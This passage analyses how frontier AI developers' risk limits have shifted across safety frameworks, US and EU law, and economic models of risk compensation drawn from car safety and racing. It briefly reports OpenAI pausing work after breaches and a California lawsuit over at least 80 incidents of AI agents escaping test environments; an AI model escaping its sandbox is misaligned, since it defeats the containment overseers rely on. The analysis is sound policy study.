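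The monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power OpenAI needs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A company that cared only about speed would not accept that. Still, the pauses do not show that OpenAI's risk tolerance fell, because a rise in its estimate of the risk would look the same from outside. Suppose it had always accepted a 1% chance of a serious escape per training run and believed the actual chance was 0.5%. If a breach raised its estimate to 3%, it would pause, fix the problem and resume once the estimate was back below 1%, without having changed its tolerance.

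Anthropic did not pause in August. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for stock market listings at the time, so a larger prize alone does not explain why only OpenAI paused. The Hugging Face breach is a more likely reason.

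### The frameworks side by side

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has changed less. The first version, from May 2024, set capability levels that call for extra precautions and discussed balancing risk against access and innovation. It also warned that some precautions lose much of their value if other developers don't adopt them. In February 2025 the company added that whether it adopted the measures might depend on what other developers did. The September 2025 version was stricter in other ways, adding a capability level for harmful manipulation and requiring safety reviews for some large internal uses.

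| Framework | Numerical or fixed limit | Benefits | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | No number; must pause if safeguards are inadequate | No test | Exception only for an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Same | No test | May lower safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No number; promises to delay only in certain situations | Must explain whether they justify the risks | Promises depend on rivals' progress and safety |
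| OpenAI, December 2023 | No probability; cannot release above "medium" risk | No test | No clause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No number; must halt at Critical until it specifies safeguards | Not among the listed factors | May lower requirements, with conditions |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | No number; capability levels | Balances risk with access and innovation | Some precautions lose value if rivals don't adopt them |
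| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Same, with more levels | Similar | Its own adoption may depend on the field |

Like Meta's framework of February 2025, xAI's framework of August 2025 allows the company to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Under xAI's framework, the expected benefits of a release may outweigh a bad test result, for example if the model would help defenders even more than it helps hackers.

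The xAI framework is also the main exception to the lack of numbers. One of its targets is for a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects. But this rate doesn't measure the probability of catastrophe, which also depends on what the answers contain. If 1,000 people each asked one such question and the model answered 1 in 20, the 50 answers could all be harmless fragments, or one could be a usable recipe.

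The clauses on rivals have changed the most consistently. In 2023 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a general exception that applied when a competitor was careless, and by April 2025 both did. Provisions for explicitly weighing benefits came later and less evenly. The written limits have therefore become more sensitive to competition than to the size of the prize.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose a new kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each successive threshold, and the limits would rise as human abilities and confidence in safety grew. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer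 would pass it.

### What the law requires

Companies that sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI define their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk. They must add a safety margin for uncertainty, and they may proceed only if they find both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. But the code sets no maximum probability, and its test does not consider what a company would gain by taking the risks. A company that expected a larger prize could still write looser criteria, though it would have to justify them.

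California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These figures set a minimum severity for the harm but no maximum probability, and the law does not forbid companies to release a model above some level of risk. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to it.

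New York's RAISE Act came closest to a legal cap on risk. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". American courts usually judge whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing the likelihood and size of the harm against the burden of avoiding it, which can include the benefits people would lose.

Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage, an expected loss of $100,000. Releasing it looks unreasonable if holding it back for more safety work would forfeit $50,000 in benefits, but could be reasonable if the delay would forfeit $5 million. Courts don't weigh risks against benefits so mechanically, but a larger prize helps the developer's case. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also used the phrase "unreasonable risk".

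Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law drops the ban, which weighed risks against benefits, and relies on disclosure requirements similar to California's. It sets no limit on risk and leaves companies to set their own.

Congress had not passed a federal standard by the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote that several serious safety proposals were taking shape there, and he supported mandatory rules that depend on a model's capabilities (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Such rules would work much like the companies' own thresholds. Lawmakers who set the capability that triggers a duty would still have to decide how much risk may remain after a company has met that duty, and whether benefits count.

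Companies also document their legal duties separately from their voluntary promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers the European and Californian rules, while its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for the company's own decisions. Anthropic also handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents. A company can therefore weaken a voluntary promise without necessarily changing the document that regulators enforce.

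### Telling the explanations apart

Revenue, capability, rivalry and regulation all grew between 2023 and 2026, so any of them could have led a company to rewrite its limits in that period, and each would leave different evidence.

| Cause of the change | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| A larger prize | Limits loosen after good news about revenue or benefits, even at a company far ahead of its rivals |
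| Better knowledge of risk | Limits move in either direction after tests or incidents, mainly for the danger concerned |
| Competition | Limits loosen when a careless rival gets close, and tighten again when rivals adopt the same safeguards |
| Law | Limits change around new rules or lawsuits, mainly in the documents that regulators can enforce |

Competition is the explanation that best fits Anthropic's 2026 revision, and it is the one the company gives. But Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to a forecast rather than to a particular rival's conduct. A company that only wanted to keep earning could give the same reason. Anthropic's promises allow a partial test. If all its competitors adopted strong safeguards and Anthropic still refused to match them, competition would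 no longer be a convincing explanation.

OpenAI's tightening followed specific breaches, which is consistent with the company having learned more about the risks. Legal pressure was also growing. California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents had escaped from test environments, and news of the lawsuit broke on the day OpenAI published its November account. OpenAI had started tightening months earlier, so the lawsuit can't have caused the first changes, though the company may already have expected legal trouble.

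Lehane writes that the recent jump in capabilities is why OpenAI now supports some California bills it had not endorsed before. More capable models mean a larger prize, so OpenAI asked for stricter rules as the prize grew. This can be consistent with the idea that larger gains make developers accept more risk, because a jump in capability also raises the danger and, in the race models, a company can keep racing and still want rules that bind its rivals.

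Published estimates of risk and benefit would be the most useful evidence on whether the prize affects the limit. If Anthropic's risk reports gave a probability of catastrophe and an estimate of the benefits, outsiders could look for two models with the same risk and different benefits. If Anthropic released only the more beneficial one, that would be good evidence that the prize affects the limit, provided that rivals and the law had not changed in between. The justifications that California requires are less useful, because a company is unlikely to write that it accepted more danger to make more money.

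Without such numbers, the best evidence would come from events that change a company's prize but not the danger of its models. For example, a court ruling on copyright might make a developer's existing business much more profitable. If companies that gained from such rulings then loosened their safety limits, while similar companies that gained nothing did not, the change in the prize would be the most likely cause.

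## What a moving risk tolerance means for the value of safety work

If developers always accept the same risk, safety research makes AI arrive sooner without making it safer. But a more capable system is a bigger prize, so there is no obvious reason for the risk they accept to stay the same as capability grows.

A small model, which is an illustration and does not come from any published work, shows how much depends on this. Risk equals the danger per unit of capability, d, times capability, C. A developer advances until the risk equals its tolerance, which changes by b% for each 1% of extra capability. If today's capability is 1 and today's tolerance is t, the developer stops when

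d × C = t × C^b

Halving d then multiplies capability by 2^(1/(1 − b)) and risk by 2^(b/(1 − b)). The table starts from a risk of 5%.

| Change in tolerance for each 1% of extra capability | Capability after the danger halves | Risk after the danger halves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.5% | 4 times as high | 10% |
| Rises by 0.2% | 2.4 times as high | 5.9% (up 19%) |
| None | 2 times as high | 5% |
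| Falls by 0.5% | 1.6 times as high | 4.0% (down 21%) |
| Falls by 2% | 1.3 times as high | 3.1% (down 37%) |

Nobody has measured b for an AI developer. It should be positive if capability mainly makes the next gain larger, and negative if capability has already made people rich and given them more to lose. If b reached 1, tolerance would rise as fast as the danger and the developer would never stop. The basic rule comes close to this when the prize is small, because the cutoff then rises almost in proportion to the gain.

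Developers respond to the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real danger. Suppose a technique cuts the danger by a quarter, but a developer with a fixed tolerance thinks it has halved it. The developer then doubles capability, and the real risk rises by 50%. *When is AI safety research harmful* describes how this could happen if AI abilities improve in sudden jumps, because some safety work could make systems look safe until they become dangerous. Tests that reveal hidden dangers instead make developers more cautious, without making the technology itself safer.

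### Why an ideal planner has no fixed tolerance

Jones's planner, who decides how long to run a dangerous AI, also responds to safety improvements. With logarithmic utility and 10% growth, the total extinction risk that the planner accepts is

1 − e^−(1 − 6δ/g)

where δ is the yearly extinction risk and g is the growth rate. The planner leaves the AI off if this would be negative. Jones reports the total risks for yearly risks of 2% and 1%, and the other figures follow from his formulas.

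| Yearly extinction risk | Total risk, gamma 1 | Expected value relative to no AI, gamma 1 | Total risk, gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1% | 33% | 1.12 | 4.4% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 1.66 | 5.3% |
| 0.25% | 57% | 2.85 | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 6.51 | 2.6% |

The total risk here depends only on the ratio of growth to yearly risk, so making AI safer changes the total in the same way as making growth faster. Under logarithmic utility, the total keeps rising as AI gets safer. When the yearly risk falls from 1% to 0.5%, the planner runs the AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the extra years add more risk than the lower yearly rate removes.

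The single-lab model in *Notes on risk compensation* gives the same formula. The lab's risk is 1 − e^−(1 − k/S), where S is the amount of safety work and k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. Setting k to 6 and S to g/δ gives Jones's result. In both models, safety work raises the risk from zero because nobody uses the technology until it is safe enough to be worthwhile. *Notes on risk compensation* gives the example of aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer planes would crash in total.

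Later safety improvements made flying much less deadly per flight. More reckless flying didn't cancel them out, because it would save passengers only a little time and money. Bounded utility similarly limits what Jones's planner gains from taking more risk. When gamma is 2, total risk peaks at a yearly risk of about 0.6% and then falls, as it does when growth speeds up.

The planner is better off even where total risk rises. With logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 0.5%, it could still stop running the AI after 40 years, at a total risk of 18%. That plan is worth 1.36 times as much as having no AI, while running the AI for 140 years is worth 1.66 times as much as having none. Many people would rather have the 18% risk, but they would be disagreeing with the planner's values, since its calculations from those values are correct.

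The case for continuing longer is weaker when gamma is 2. At the same yearly risk, stopping after the original 4.5 years gives a total risk of 2.2%. Continuing until year 11 raises the total risk to 5.3% and improves the expected outcome by only about 1.4%. A planner who thought extinction even a few times worse than Jones assumes would keep much more of the safety improvement.

### When going further is a bad bargain

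Drivers who go faster because their cars are safer save time, which Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* counts as a benefit. Deaths and injuries alone therefore do not show whether a safety rule made people better off. But pedestrians share the danger from faster driving without saving any time. This problem does not arise for Jones's planner, because the people who bear the extra risk also receive the extra consumption.

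When AI firms race, even they may gain almost nothing from going faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three laboratories whose safety research becomes 25% more productive. They respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%, but it would have fallen to 63% if they had kept their pace.

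By the paper's formulas, this extra speed ends the dangerous period about one month sooner. Because all three laboratories speed up equally, none gains an advantage over its rivals. Their only gain is the month's earlier arrival, which they value at about 0.25% of the prize, and they accept three percentage points of extra risk to get it. For several larger improvements in safety research, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. A shared rule that maximised the laboratories' joint payoff would also let them speed up after the 25% improvement, but the risk under that rule would still fall from 5.8% to 4.9%.

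Safety progress can also encourage restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed from moment to moment, and disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of what is known to be safe. Faster safety progress makes a careful pace easier to sustain, presumably because pauses are shorter. However, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the technology can.

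Developers therefore have a reason to wait if they expect AI to be safer next year, as in Binder's timing rule, but a safety technique that is ready today makes launching today more attractive.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* raises the separate worry that without regulation, only cautious companies will adopt new safeguards. If the safeguards slow these companies down, reckless ones will take the lead, even if no company's risk tolerance has changed. This worry applies mainly to safeguards that are expensive or slow. Some safety techniques also make a product more reliable and easier to sell, so reckless companies have a reason to adopt them too.

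### Two cutoffs and one improvement

Binder warned in 2021 that spreading a safety technique could increase existential risk if the technique brought the danger below a selfish actor's cutoff but not below humanity's. In the earlier example of Binder's timing rule, safety improves by 10% a year and humanity's cutoff is about 1%. A government that faces a 1% yearly risk of being destroyed in a nuclear war has a cutoff of about 9%, because it wants the AI's protection.

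Suppose that launching now carries a 12% risk and a new technique halves it to 6%. The government would have waited without the technique, but now it launches immediately, at about six times the risk that humanity should accept.

Whether the technique did any harm depends on what would have happened without it. If the risk had kept falling by 10% a year, the government would have launched within three years at a 9% risk, so the technique made the world safer. It could have done harm if those three years would have given other countries time to stop the launch.

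Suppose they might have agreed on a binding rule that held everyone to humanity's cutoff. Reaching that cutoff would take about 25 years, and the total risk, including other catastrophes during the wait, would be about 3.4%. Without the rule, it would be about 9.3%. The technique therefore increases the risk only if the chance of agreement was above about 57%. If the technique had lowered the launch risk only to 8.5%, that threshold would be 14%. An improvement that barely makes a launch acceptable to a selfish actor is much more likely to increase the total risk than a large improvement is.

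### How large the offset is in other fields

Peltzman's 1975 study examined the first American car safety regulations, from 1966, which required seat belts and other devices. He recalls in *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (Chicago Booth Review, 2016) that his research assistant could find no sign that the regulations had lowered the death rate, and that further work suggested they had caused more accidents. Robertson summarises the finding in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) as more deaths outside the car cancelling the gains for people inside it.

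Later estimates of the offset were mostly smaller. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the protection from the devices seemed to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. But *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1992) found a substantial, though imprecisely estimated, offset.

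These studies used totals for whole populations, which can mislead if careful drivers are the first to buy safer cars. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) instead followed 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Careful drivers were more likely to get airbags and antilock brakes, but neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers took this as a sign that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

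But their data cannot show whether the offset was complete or partial, because the sample included only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Engineers had expected early airbags to prevent about 20% of injuries, a difference of roughly three accidents even if every car had had an airbag.

The best evidence for a full offset comes from motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded more strongly to changes that made crashes less deadly. *Notes on risk compensation* also reports strong evidence of compensation in NASCAR, and suggests this is because a racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, while an ordinary driver only gets home a little earlier.

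Most cyclists do not seem to compensate at all. Of the 23 studies in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (2019), 18 found no support for the idea that helmets encourage risky riding and three had mixed results. The two that supported it came from the same laboratory.

*No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* reports that participants in a randomised trial of daily HIV-prevention pills did not take more sexual risks. They may have stayed careful because they could have been getting a placebo. According to *Questioning risk compensation*, condom use fell among high-risk groups as these pills became widely available, though it is unclear whether the pills were the cause. But the pills can be more than 99% effective, so people would need about a hundred times as much exposure to HIV to cancel the protection. A very large improvement in safety is hard to offset when there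 is a practical limit to how much more risk people can take.

On this evidence, people usually offset only part of a safety improvement, but they offset more of it in contests. A race between AI developers is closer to Formula One than to ordinary driving, and developers have much more room to increase capability than cyclists have to increase speed. The comparison has limits because a racing driver does not endanger the whole world and faces much less outside pressure to slow down.

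A developer can offset a safety improvement only if safety concerns were holding it back. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training models on human feedback, which makes them more reliable, may have made some companies comfortable with releasing more capable models. A commenter on the post objected that companies had little restraint to relax. The post's author agreed that this was mostly true at the time but expected it to change. By autumn 2026, OpenAI had paused training and delayed a model over safety, so better safeguards could now speed up its work directly.

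### When a fixed tolerance is close enough

A fixed tolerance is a reasonable approximation when extra capability hardly changes the value of the prize. At gamma 2, for example, the cutoff barely moves once incomes pass ten times today's. If capability rises in proportion to income, b in the small model is only about 0.04 between ten and a hundred times today's income, so halving the danger would raise a 5% risk to about 5.1%.

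Assuming a fixed risk tolerance can work over a few months, when neither the prize nor the developer's wealth changes much. But developers may need longer than that to offset a safety improvement by building and releasing more capable systems, and until they do, the full improvement reduces the risk. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), harsimony argues that the accepted risk has to keep falling over many decisions, or the repeated gambles will end in ruin.

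A law can fix the risk tolerance. Under Gan's ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, developers must slow down whenever they would otherwise exceed it, so better safety research mainly shortens the delay. The ceiling delays development by up to 52 months if safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, and by 25 months if it is half as productive.

A rule that fixes the pace of development has the opposite effect, because developers cannot use a safety improvement to go faster. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that moves computing power from customers to safety research while every new capability still arrives on its original date. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the dangerous period, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance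 starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.
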